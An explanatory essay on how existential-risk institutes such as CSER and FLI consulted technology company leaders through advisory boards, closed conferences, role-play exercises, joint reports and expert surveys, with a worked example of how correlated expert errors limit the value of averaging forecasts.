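# Advice from technology company leaders in existential-risk research, and the case for guiding technology rather than halting it

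## Why existential-risk institutes turned to technology companies

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples include the impact of a very large asteroid and a nuclear war that left the survivors unable to rebuild civilisation. A small number of university centres and non-profit research bodies mainly study such risks, and several of them have asked for advice from the founders, executives and senior researchers of technology companies, whose products may add to the danger. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has done this since it began in 2012, and one of its three founders came from the software industry.

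CSER at first defined its subject more narrowly. In his essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), the philosopher Huw Price, another of the founders, used the term only for dangers that arise from human technology and so are roughly "our fault". He excluded asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them comparatively well and he thought them comparatively minor. Around 2017 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave the journalist Richard Sergay the broader definition above, though he also said the centre worked mostly on new technologies and human damage to the planet.

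Most disasters, even terrible ones, do not meet the definition of an existential risk. Price told Sergay that an engineered pandemic as bad as the influenza of 1918 could kill millions without ending civilisation. To get to an existential biological threat, he had to imagine something like a virus that attacked every species of grass. He cares about the distinction because of an argument from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. People tend to see little difference between a disease that kills 98 per cent of the population and one that kills everybody, but killing the last 2 per cent also prevents all future generations, possibly many billions of people, from ever living.

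People easily mix up the terms for the possible responses to a dangerous technology. Suppose a company trains a more capable AI model every six months. *Steering* means that the company continues development but changes what it builds, in what order or with what safeguards. For example, it might finish a tool that repairs security holes before it works on anything that could exploit them. *Pacing* means deliberately going slower, such as training one new model a year instead of two. A *pause* means that the company stops training models until a set date, such as 1 January, or until a condition is met, such as outside examiners confirming that its last model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A *halt* is a stop with no date or condition for resuming. A pause or halt is called a *moratorium* if a whole research community agrees to it or an authority imposes it. These categories overlap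 in practice. Steering usually slows development a little because safeguards take time, and a pause becomes a halt if nobody can meet its condition.

### How CSER began

In the summer of 2011 Price was in Copenhagen for a conference. On the way to the dinner, as Sophie Hebden reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), he happened to share a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and one of the founders of the internet telephone service Skype. Price asked him what he did these days. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. He thought his own chance of dying in an AI-related accident was as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. (In the version that Price gave the University of Cambridge for its announcement of the centre, Tallinn felt this only in his pessimistic moments.)

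Price already knew the idea behind the worry. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could take over its own improvement, get better with each round, and leave humans far behind. But before the taxi ride with Tallinn, Price had never met anyone who found the matter so pressing, let alone anyone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". He was reacting to the person more than to an argument, and he acknowledged in the same essay that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day. He did think that machines might one day outdo human intelligence, and he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would come through in reasonable shape.

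Tallinn's background made the danger of advanced AI harder to dismiss as a fantasy of people who did not understand computers, because he understood them very well and took the danger seriously. But Skype was a communications company, and although Tallinn has also invested in AI companies, he was not running a laboratory that built advanced AI, so he could not report from inside one.

Price was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, where he knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had warned for years about threats from technology, especially biotechnology, but he told Hebden that he wanted "more and better-directed technology". Price thought he could act as a catalyst between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and at that meeting the three agreed to set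 up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its website went up in June 2012. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for the national assessment of university research, dates the centre's founding to November of that year. For almost three years after that, CSER was mainly a network of people. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

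### The other institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with the concept of existential risk. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, which appears in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, saying that the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. One of its offshoots, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*.

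Cambridge has a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), whose proposal was developed at CSER. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced a grant of £10 million over ten years from a British charitable trust, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CFI studies AI's opportunities as well as its dangers, and its mission includes "strong links to technologists", according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* records that the university brought CSER, CFI and a third centre together in November 2023. Their shared home, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, still listed all three in summer 2026. CSER's director, the historian Matthew Connelly, left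 for Columbia University, and the centre advertised the post for an initial term of one year in *Director (Fixed term)* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2024). CSER was nonetheless recruiting again for 2026, as the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* shows.

CSER and CFI are academic bodies, as FHI was, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a non-profit organisation that volunteers in Boston once ran. In autumn 2026, on the web page where it republishes Hebden's article, FLI says it has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. It also campaigns, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

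### What the institutes wanted from companies

Price told Sergay that people who study these risks need horizontal connections between academic disciplines. He said they also need to be "very well connected vertically", by which he meant upwards to the policy world and downwards to technology companies, and that this had been part of the model from the beginning. In 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told its management board that its connections with technology companies gave it exposure to "the cutting edge of industrial R&D" and a chance "to nudge powerful companies towards more responsible practices".

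Existential-risk researchers need knowledge of the technology because, as Price pointed out to Sergay, estimating how dangerous AI or synthetic biology will be this century requires predicting how powerful it will become. His own rough guess for each was between 0 and 10 per cent, and he said that most of it came from talking to people who knew more than he did. But those people disagree. In 2015 some leading developers expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years and others thought it might take 300, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden. A Cambridge zoologist had also reminded Price that in many areas even experts forecast little better than chance. Conversations with company researchers are therefore probably much more useful for learning what a technology can do now than for predicting what it will do in thirty years.

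It has become hard for universities to find out even what AI can already do. In 2026 UKRI, the British government's research funding agency, launched two AI research labs with about £8 million each in initial funding, and conceded that the country could not win simply by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing power. UKRI was writing about money, but the gap in spending implies a gap in knowledge. A research group that cannot afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) does not see what went into the training data, how the model's abilities grew as the company added computing power, which dangerous abilities turned up in tests before release, what the unreleased models can do, or when the next one is due. Academics can examine a finished product from the outside, but for most of the rest they depend on what the company chooses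 to tell them.

In biotechnology, by contrast, CSER could bring together a co-author of disputed research and one of its critics without asking a company for anything, because both were university scientists. In early 2015 it hosted a debate on experiments that had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had co-authored one of the original studies, defended the research. His opponent, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had calculated that one laboratory doing such work for one year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Hebden reports that Lipsitch thought the research too dangerous even if that figure was a thousand times too high. Smith answered that the world needed the results to know whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural pandemic.

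The institutes also had an image problem. Extinction by machine sounded like science fiction in 2012, and Price told the University of Cambridge that it would be an additional danger if the subject stayed outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons. CSER put respected names on its advisory board partly "to counter any perception of flakiness", he told Hebden. By 2015 he thought the plan was working, and that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, thanks in part to CSER. But the founders of the AI company DeepMind and other prominent figures had voiced their own concerns in the months before, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to CSER. A famous engineer's support is also a reason to look into a risk, but very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

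The most ambitious of these aims is to influence what companies do. Price thought social pressure could help achieve it. He told Sergay that technologists, like everyone else, are fallible, open to influence and keen on the approval of their peers. If their community admires developers who consult widely and take care, and stigmatises companies that do not, some of the pressure to behave well comes from within the industry. His example was Uber, which had just received "a very big nudge" from the authorities in London. The example arguably weakens his case, since a public authority has powers over a company that a research centre lacks. Price did not rule out regulation. He expected discussions about it to be difficult because large companies were doing very well out of AI, and he hoped that an early habit of cooperation would make them easier.

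In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed the publication of some of its results. In a case study, the University of Cambridge presents this as a company following the advice of a report that CSER had co-written a year before. OpenAI held back publication but not development, so this was steering in the sense above. The timing and the content of the advice fit the university's account, but the evidence that the advice caused the delay is thin. The university wrote the case study to persuade assessors that its research had made a difference, and the supporting testimonial it lists comes from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI technologists with which CSER staff had worked, rather than from OpenAI.

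Companies may have their own reasons for joining such a community, which raises the problem of *conflict of interest*, where an adviser's other interests could improperly influence the advice, whether or not they do. A scientist who owns shares in a vaccine manufacturer and sits on the panel that judges its vaccine has a conflict of interest even if she votes against the vaccine. By this definition, almost any company leader who advises an existential-risk institute about technology the company sells has one too, however honest that leader is. Choosing more honest advisers would not remove the problem, because the job that gives these people useful inside knowledge also gives them something to lose.

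## Advisory boards, visits and closed meetings

An institute that wants to learn from a company leader can offer her a seat on its advisory board, host her for a few weeks, or invite her to a meeting with other experts that is closed to the press. CSER has done or planned all of these, and its staff have also taken part in the Partnership on AI, a coalition that technology companies set up. Some arrangements demand more of the leader than others. A board member may do no more than let the institute print her name, whereas a conference panelist has to answer questions.

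### The advisory board

An advisory board costs little because its members need no salary or office, and CSER had one well before it had a research team. By May 2014 the members included the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. That month all three joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI (University of Cambridge, 2014). Another adviser, the geneticist George Church, sat on a panel with Tallinn at the launch of FLI, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

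Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, probably joined CSER's board around the summer of 2014. CSER's notice welcoming him is undated, but the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), a blog post from 1 September, already lists him among the advisers. Musk gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October, according to domain-b's *Elon Musk funds Oxford, Cambridge research on safe and beneficial AI* (2015). Within about a week, a news item on CSER's website, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, said he had joined "several months ago". By 1 November he had also joined FLI's board, according to Muehlhauser (2014) in *MIRI’s November Newsletter*, written for supporters of another institute in the field.

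Musk has since left CSER's board. A list that CSER published while Matthew Connelly was its director includes fifteen members and a secretary, but not Musk. It is unclear when or why he left. Six of the fifteen held another position at CSER, as co-founder, director, deputy director or research affiliate. Tallinn was the only prominent technology entrepreneur on the list.

CSER was open about wanting respected names partly to make the centre look serious, as Price had told Hebden. A famous person can help with that without advising anyone. When CSER welcomed Musk, it described his companies and his public warnings about AI but did not mention anything he would do for the centre. It did name a task for Russell, a university professor, who would "provide guidance and advice to CSER's research team" on safe ways to develop advanced AI.

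Musk's known contributions are a public warning, a conference talk and a large donation to AI safety research. At MIT he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. A research centre might well want to know that a technology executive thinks this, but CSER did not need Musk on its board to learn it, because he said it to an audience of students.

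The best evidence that board members gave real advice comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh's interview with Sergay. He said that the economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist William Sutherland had guided the centre on biodiversity loss, and that Rees was advising it on engineered viruses and biological weapons. Price, Tallinn and Russell had raised the concern that people might one day build AI systems they could not effectively control. Tallinn is the only one of these six from the technology business, and as a founder of the centre he would have had its attention even without a board seat. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* also describes him as an active investor in start-ups and a donor to other organisations in the field.

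CSER also had few people to advise in its first three years. Advisers can still help a new centre choose its subjects, and Hebden credits Rees's influence for CSER's early decision to study synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering as well as AI. A company leader might similarly have told CSER that its plans relied on an outdated view of what AI could do. CSER has not publicised any such advice from Musk or another executive on its board.

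### The visits planned in 2015

In the spring of 2015 CSER planned to sponsor visits from industry researchers and leaders. Hebden describes the plan as exchanging a few weeks of staff time for expert knowledge "at the frontier of developments". CSER hoped to compare innovators' views on the size of the risks and how soon they might arrive, and expected this to help most where the uncertainty was largest.

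A visit of several weeks has an advantage over a board seat because researchers can ask follow-up questions instead of relying on a prepared talk. If an engineer tells a CSER researcher on Monday that a certain kind of AI system could not plan a cyberattack, and the researcher finds a counterexample by Thursday, the two can discuss it in person.

It is doubtful whether the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) carried out the plan. The University of Cambridge, in its case study for the national research assessment, counts more than 60 visitors to the centre but does not say how many came from companies. CSER named its visitors in a spring 2019 report to its management board. They included a former British defence secretary, a foreign policy adviser from the Australian prime minister's office, a former adviser to the Finnish president and several university academics. The visitor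 closest to industry was Eva Vivalt, an academic economist leading a study of basic income for Y Combinator Research, the research arm of a start-up investor.

In a report written in February 2020, CSER listed philosophers, students and forecasters among its visitors, but again described nobody as coming from a company. It held one meeting that January with the foresight group of Cambridge Display Technologies, a local company. The programme does not appear in any of these three accounts, though people from industry could still have visited between 2015 and 2018, or made visits that CSER preferred not to publicise.

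Researchers visited companies more often than company staff visited research centres. Haydn Belfield of CSER attended an event run by a Google research group in November 2019, and in the same report the centre claimed to have engaged decision-makers at Google and DeepMind. Such visits are easier for everybody, since the company's staff do not have to leave their work. They also give the company more control, because it decides whom and what the visitor sees.

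The people a centre would most like to host are probably the hardest to get. An engineer's understanding of an unreleased model makes her valuable to both the centre and her employer, and she has usually signed an agreement not to discuss the model. Someone who has recently left a company may have more time, but her knowledge will soon be out of date.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Busy people can more easily make time for a short meeting. About 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 for a conference called *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*. According to CSER (2015), FLI organised it with CSER's help and Tallinn funded it.

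Company leaders helped shape the meeting from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific programme committee, five of whom worked for companies. The five were DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so four of the five ultimately worked for Google.

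The organisers asked the participants about AI's effect on the economy, about law and ethics, and about whether and when somebody would create human-level AI. The session on human-level AI began with short talks by Hassabis, by Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and by Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, and a panel discussion followed. In an evening discussion titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Musk, Tallinn, Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman took up the idea that Good had proposed in 1965. The organisers also left more than two hours on each of the two full days for small groups to talk on the beach.

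The organizers kept journalists out, and the public learned of the conference only after it had ended, according to the forum post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. FLI applied what it called Chatham House Rules, under which nobody could share another person's talk or statements without permission. This was stricter than the usual rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it.

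Such a rule can help people speak openly. Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes that her employer pays too little attention to safety. If a newspaper may quote her, she will probably say nothing, or something bland that the press office has approved. In a closed room she might describe the problem to people who know how to solve it. Similarly, a scientist who suggests that human-level AI could arrive in ten years does not want to see his guess in a headline, especially if he thinks it is unlikely.

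But the rule protected speakers only from the press and others outside the room. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, took part, so a Google employee who voiced doubts about the company risked being heard by its chief lawyer. Engineers from rival companies were also present, and the rule did not make it safe to tell them about an unreleased system. The meeting was probably better at drawing out frank opinions than technical secrets, which were the part of the companies' knowledge that academics could least easily get elsewhere.

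FLI later published the programme, the names of the participants and many of the slides, including those of 13 of the 17 main speakers. Of the other four, two spoke about law and two were Hassabis and Musk, so an outsider can read what most of the professors presented but not what the two best-known company leaders did. It would be unfair to make much of this, because some people speak without slides, and George of Vicarious did share his.

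The conference produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter supporting that research. Leading AI scientists signed the letter, and Musk gave $10 million for a programme of grants, most of it for technical work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took applications from 22 January, less than three weeks after the conference ended, according to its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015). In July, FLI gave CSER and FHI a £1 million grant, partly from Musk's money, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

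Unlike most conferences, the meeting quickly led to new research. The open letter is weaker evidence of influence on the companies. It called for research to make AI safer and more useful but did not ask anyone to delay or give up a product, so a company could sign it without changing its plans. Expert forecasts varied widely that year, so the participants must have disagreed about a good deal, but a letter that everyone is willing to sign has to leave those disagreements out.

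### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held a second conference two years later at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA. Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* dates it to 5 to 8 January 2017 and puts attendance at more than 100. The archived encyclopaedia entry *Future of Life Institute* lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as attendees, along with Musk and Bostrom. All three founders of CSER spoke, according to CSER (2017). The conference was also private, but FLI was more open this time and put videos of it online.

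The participants agreed on 23 principles for the development of AI. Under the one on avoiding a race, teams that build AI systems should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER's researchers and advisers had helped develop and agree on the principles, but he did not say which advisers or principles. More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, and the encyclopaedia gives a later count of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

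The principles went further than the open letter of 2015, since a company that cuts corners to beat a rival clearly violates one of them. But the text does not define corner-cutting, and nobody is responsible for checking for it. If a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to four because a competitor is about to release a model, its chief executive can say that four weeks were enough. To dispute that, a critic would need to know what the company's own testers had said, and that information is kept inside the company.

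Confidentiality makes this kind of criticism harder. For example, the head of an AI company might tell a closed meeting that no responsible company would release a model after only four weeks of tests, and then do so himself a few years later. Everyone who attended would know that he had changed his mind or that his earlier statement was for show, but none of them would be allowed to say so. He would have gained a reputation for responsibility among the experts, and the public could not hold him to the statement that earned it.

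Closed meetings are therefore much easier to defend when they collect forecasts and worries than when they produce promises, because a promise is worth very little unless the public knows who made it. A forecast can be useful to researchers even if it is anonymous. For example, the organisers could publish that 12 of 20 company researchers expected a certain capability within ten years, without naming the 12. Publishing the participants, the programme and the funders, as FLI did after Puerto Rico, also helps, because readers can at least see which interests were represented and which were missing.

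### Exercises in which participants play a part

In a role-playing exercise, company leaders act out decisions that they would only describe at a conference. Tallinn helped to organise a workshop of this kind, in which a red team invented ways for AI to cause harm and a blue team tried to stop them. The format comes from computer security, where companies hire people to attack their own systems. It helps correct a common weakness of expert panels, whose members can agree that a safeguard sounds sensible without anybody trying to get round it.

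Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), ran scenario exercises to explore what might happen as AI developed and to teach participants about the difficulties ahead. According to CSER, he had run more than a dozen by the spring of 2019, with some participants from leading AI laboratories. By the following autumn he was calling the game *Intelligence Rising*. Ross Gruetzemacher, who visited CSER in the summer of 2019, contributed substantially to the game's development, so CSER's visitors helped with its work on AI, though they were not the industry leaders of the 2015 plan.

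A simple example shows what such a game can add to a questionnaire. One player runs an AI company and another runs its main competitor. The first learns that her new model has failed a safety test and that the competitor will release a similar model in a month. She can spend the month repairing her model or release it now. On a questionnaire, she would very likely have chosen the repair. In the game, with her competitor sitting across the table, she may find reasons to think the test was too strict.

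The game also makes it easier for company employees to speak candidly. An engineer who plays a government minister can argue that the companies need strict regulation and, if her manager hears about it, explain that she was playing a role. The rule in Puerto Rico also encouraged candour, but it required everybody to keep quiet afterwards.

But players in a game don't risk their jobs or large sums of money, and people who agree to spend a day on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Avin did not present the exercises as forecasts. In his paper *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), which the same report summarises, he concluded that no existing tool can reliably predict the future of AI. He recommended role play to widen the range of futures that people consider and to give them a common language for discussing those futures. By that standard, an exercise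 succeeds if a participant from an AI company leaves worried about a problem she had not considered. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens, or whether she can do anything about the problem back at work.

### The Partnership on AI

The exercises and conferences each lasted a few days at most, but the Partnership on AI was meant to be permanent. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as a non-profit to work out good practice for the industry, and universities and campaigning organisations joined them as members.

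CSER took part through Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended a meeting of the Partnership in the period covered by the spring 2019 report and worked with its group on safety-critical AI on several proposals for safety and strategy projects. He went to a meeting of all the partners that September. CSER researchers then helped the Partnership write a report on when AI companies should publish their research and when they should withhold it. A standing body has an advantage for this work because people can raise a problem, draft a proposal and argue about it with the companies over several months.

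The Partnership's weakness is that the companies under discussion also founded it. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of its member companies, and the Partnership continued without it. Members can at least resign and explain their reasons in public, as Access Now did, but participants in a closed conference have no comparable way to protest.

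The University of Cambridge makes a much larger claim for CSER's work with the industry. In a case study, it says that OpenAI followed the advice of a report on malicious uses of AI when it delayed publication in 2019, and that the delay started a widespread debate and changed behaviour across the AI community. The report came out of a workshop that CSER held with FHI.

This is the university's own account, and most of its figures count activities rather than effects. More than 35 expert workshops and two international conferences show that CSER was busy and that people were willing to come, but not that a company did anything differently. Establishing that would require someone at the company to say that it had planned to publish on a certain date and changed the plan after reading the report.

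The university did find witnesses of this kind for CSER's political work. The coordinator of a parliamentary group on future generations said the group would not exist without CSER's research, and Lord Bird said much the same about his draft bill on the subject. Both were describing work they had helped to run. The university lists no witness from a company for the change in the AI companies, only the Partnership's testimonial.

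## Joint reports and expert surveys

The views company staff share with an institute usually reach the public through a joint report or a survey. A report gives readers an argument and a list of recommendations, while a survey gives them a number, such as the median year in which experts expect AI to match human professionals. A report can explain how a danger would arise, but readers can't tell how many of its authors agree with any given sentence. Survey results make disagreement visible, but their reliability depends on the question and on who was chosen to answer it.

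### From a workshop in Oxford to a report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which the University of Cambridge credits with changing OpenAI's conduct, began at a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The report lists 36 participants, seven of whom worked for companies that developed AI: three for DeepMind, two for OpenAI and one each for Google and Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and non-profit organisations.

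On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups discussed how people might misuse AI and how others could defend against it. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible, and the vote helped decide what went into the report. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER, who chaired the workshop, wrote a draft with their co-authors and sent it to all attendees and some other experts. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, so readers know who attended but not which company employee proposed or opposed a measure.

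The published report has 26 authors, of whom eleven were at FHI or CSER and five worked for companies. Three of the five were at OpenAI and two at Endgame, a computer security firm. No author was from DeepMind, Google or Microsoft.

The report made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is *dual-use*, meaning people can use it for good or harm. The field should borrow methods from computer security, which has more experience with such problems, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. All four are sensible, but like the 2015 open letter, they did not commit any company to anything.

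The ideas for further work are more specific. One is for researchers to assess risks before publication by asking what would happen if everybody had a new capability, and then decide how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud but security researchers might want to study. They left open what kind of assessment AI researchers would be willing to consider.

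OpenAI's delayed publication in 2019 fits this idea well, but three OpenAI employees were among the report's authors, including Jack Clark, who came third in the order of contribution. If OpenAI's staff already favoured holding back risky results, they may have brought the idea to the report rather than taken it from there. Joint authorship probably makes a company more likely to follow a recommendation, but it also makes the institute's influence harder to establish. That should matter a lot to a donor deciding whether to pay for another workshop, though not much to an institute that only wants safer conduct.

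Another idea in the report was to let people use an AI capability on central computers without giving them the underlying code. Leading AI companies now offer many of their best models this way. They would very likely have done so even without the report, because it lets them charge for each use and makes copying harder.

Brundage and colleagues left out the danger of a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, calling such threats real and urgent but beyond the scope of the report. The company employees therefore helped to describe what criminals and hostile governments might do with AI, but said little about what their own employers might do under competitive pressure. The omission may have been innocent, but it means the report doesn't show how company staff see competition.

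### The 2020 report on checking companies' claims

Many of the same people did take up competition two years later. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how outsiders, including rival companies, could check what an AI developer says about its own work. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the project began in earnest with a workshop that Avin co-led in San Francisco in April 2019. Company staff had a larger part this time. Of the 59 authors, ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation, five listed Google and one Intel. Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI. Two of the five lead authors were at OpenAI and two were at CSER.

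The central idea is the *verifiable claim*, a statement precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. An outsider with the right access could test the claim "We used this much computing power to train the model, and here is how we measured it," whereas "We act in society's interests" is too vague to check. The ten recommendations include red teaming, payments to people who find flaws, sharing information about accidents, and public money for computing power so that academics can test what companies say. The report does not ask companies to submit to outside audits, but it does ask for a task force to study how such audits might be conducted and paid for.

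According to the report, specialists drafted the parts on methods they knew and outside reviewers commented on particular portions, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole. Fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and the authors acknowledged that it lacked people from poorer communities and from other parts of the world. During review, the lead authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims. They also warned that, apart from the lead authors, a person's name on the report did not imply agreement with all of it, so it would be wrong to say that 59 experts endorsed the ten recommendations.

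By 2023 some of these proposals were widely accepted. That year, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* surveyed experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society on 50 safety practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed that these companies should use red teams and let third parties audit their models. Agreeing with a practice is much easier than adopting it, particularly when it means letting outsiders examine an unreleased model. Red teaming has since become routine at the leading companies, but computer security firms had already used it for years, so the two reports probably did no more than speed up its spread.

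### Comments without control of the text

Companies had a smaller role in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment for governments of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, who had also put his name to the 2020 report, chaired the 2026 report. People from AI companies could comment on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content.

This arrangement keeps much of what is useful about company advice. If an engineer points out that a draft misdescribes how companies test their models, the writers can look for evidence and correct the draft. They can ignore her if she objects to a sentence because it embarrasses her employer. A co-author has more leverage because she can threaten to take her name off the report, but a reviewer can still influence the text by choosing not to mention something.

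### Expert elicitation, step by step

The University of Cambridge says the 2018 report was produced through *structured expert elicitation*, which it defines as consulting experts where data are insufficient, in a way that controls for possible bias. The term usually means a stricter procedure than the one used in Oxford.

Suppose an institute wants to know how likely it is that by the end of 2028 an AI model will be able to teach a beginner to grow a harmless virus in a laboratory. The organisers first choose the experts, perhaps four company researchers who have tested such models, four virologists and four people with good records as forecasters. "Teach a beginner" is too vague, so they then specify that at least five of ten people without laboratory training must succeed within eight weeks, and name who will judge the result.

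In the *Delphi method*, each expert writes down a probability and the reasons for it before hearing from anyone else. A company researcher might say 70 per cent and a virologist 20. The organisers show the group the answers and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them. The company researcher might learn that one step depends on a manual skill that is hard to learn from text, and the virologist might learn that the model can diagnose a failed culture from a photograph. Everyone then revises their estimate in private, and the process repeats for several rounds. Anonymity lets a junior employee disagree with a famous scientist, or with her own boss, without anyone knowing.

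The organisers pool the final answers, often by taking the median, which a single extreme answer barely affects. When the date arrives, they score the forecasts, commonly with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the beginners succeed, the forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64. A bad forecaster can be lucky on one question, but after fifty the organisers would know whose judgement to trust.

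Brundage and colleagues do not describe any private estimates, anonymous revision or scoring at the Oxford workshop. They were mainly collecting dangers and remedies, and a list of remedies can't be scored with the Brier formula. A group can still compile such a list more formally. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used the Delphi method to find out which questions and methods experts would prioritize, and one of the highest priorities was checking how accurate forecasts turn out to be. The university's label suggests more protection against bias than a vote after a day of discussion can provide.

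### What averaging can and cannot do

The argument for asking many experts is that their mistakes partly cancel out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, mentions a long-term study in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But it gives combining forecasts as one reason to be more hopeful, since a combined forecast is often much better than that of an expert picked at random.

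How much better depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Let *n* be the number of experts, *v* the variance of each expert's error (the average squared size of the error, if the errors are right on average) and *c* the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* terms of size *v*, one for each expert, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *cv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

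*v*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

The term (1 − *c*)/*n* shrinks as the group grows, but *c* does not. Suppose the standard deviation of each expert's error is 20 percentage points, so *v* is 400, and the correlation is 0.5. Averaging ten experts' estimates reduces the standard deviation to 14.8 points. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 14.2, so the extra ninety interviews add little accuracy. If the errors were independent, ten experts would reduce it to 6.3. Even an infinite number of experts with a correlation of 0.5 would be no more accurate than two with independent errors.

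Company researchers could easily have correlated errors because they read the same internal results, eat lunch together and hear the same arguments from their managers. If five of the ten experts come from companies and five from universities, with errors correlated at 0.5 within each group and uncorrelated between groups, the standard deviation falls to 11.0 points, lower than with a hundred experts from one group. In practice the two groups read many of the same papers, so the gain would be smaller, but adding a different kind of expert usually helps more than adding more of the same kind.

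For the same reason, participants should give private estimates before the discussion. Talking spreads information, which makes each person's error smaller, but it also makes the errors more alike.

The formula assumes that the experts' errors average to zero. If every expert puts the probability 15 points too high, the average of a thousand experts is still 15 points too high. Surveying more experts only makes the wrong number look more certain. Scoring past forecasts is one of the few ways to detect a shared bias.

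### Surveys that include company staff

An open survey leaves out most of these steps. The organisers publish a questionnaire, and people who consider themselves experts answer it once, without seeing each other's reasons or revising their answers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Studying People to Study AI*, which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. They recruited mainly from the attendees of a conference, added an open call on social media, and let people identify themselves as working in the field. They did not pay respondents, 70.9 per cent of whom worked in universities. This was a reasonable way to find out what obstacles researchers face in their work, as the survey intended, but it would be a poor way to find out what AI companies know.

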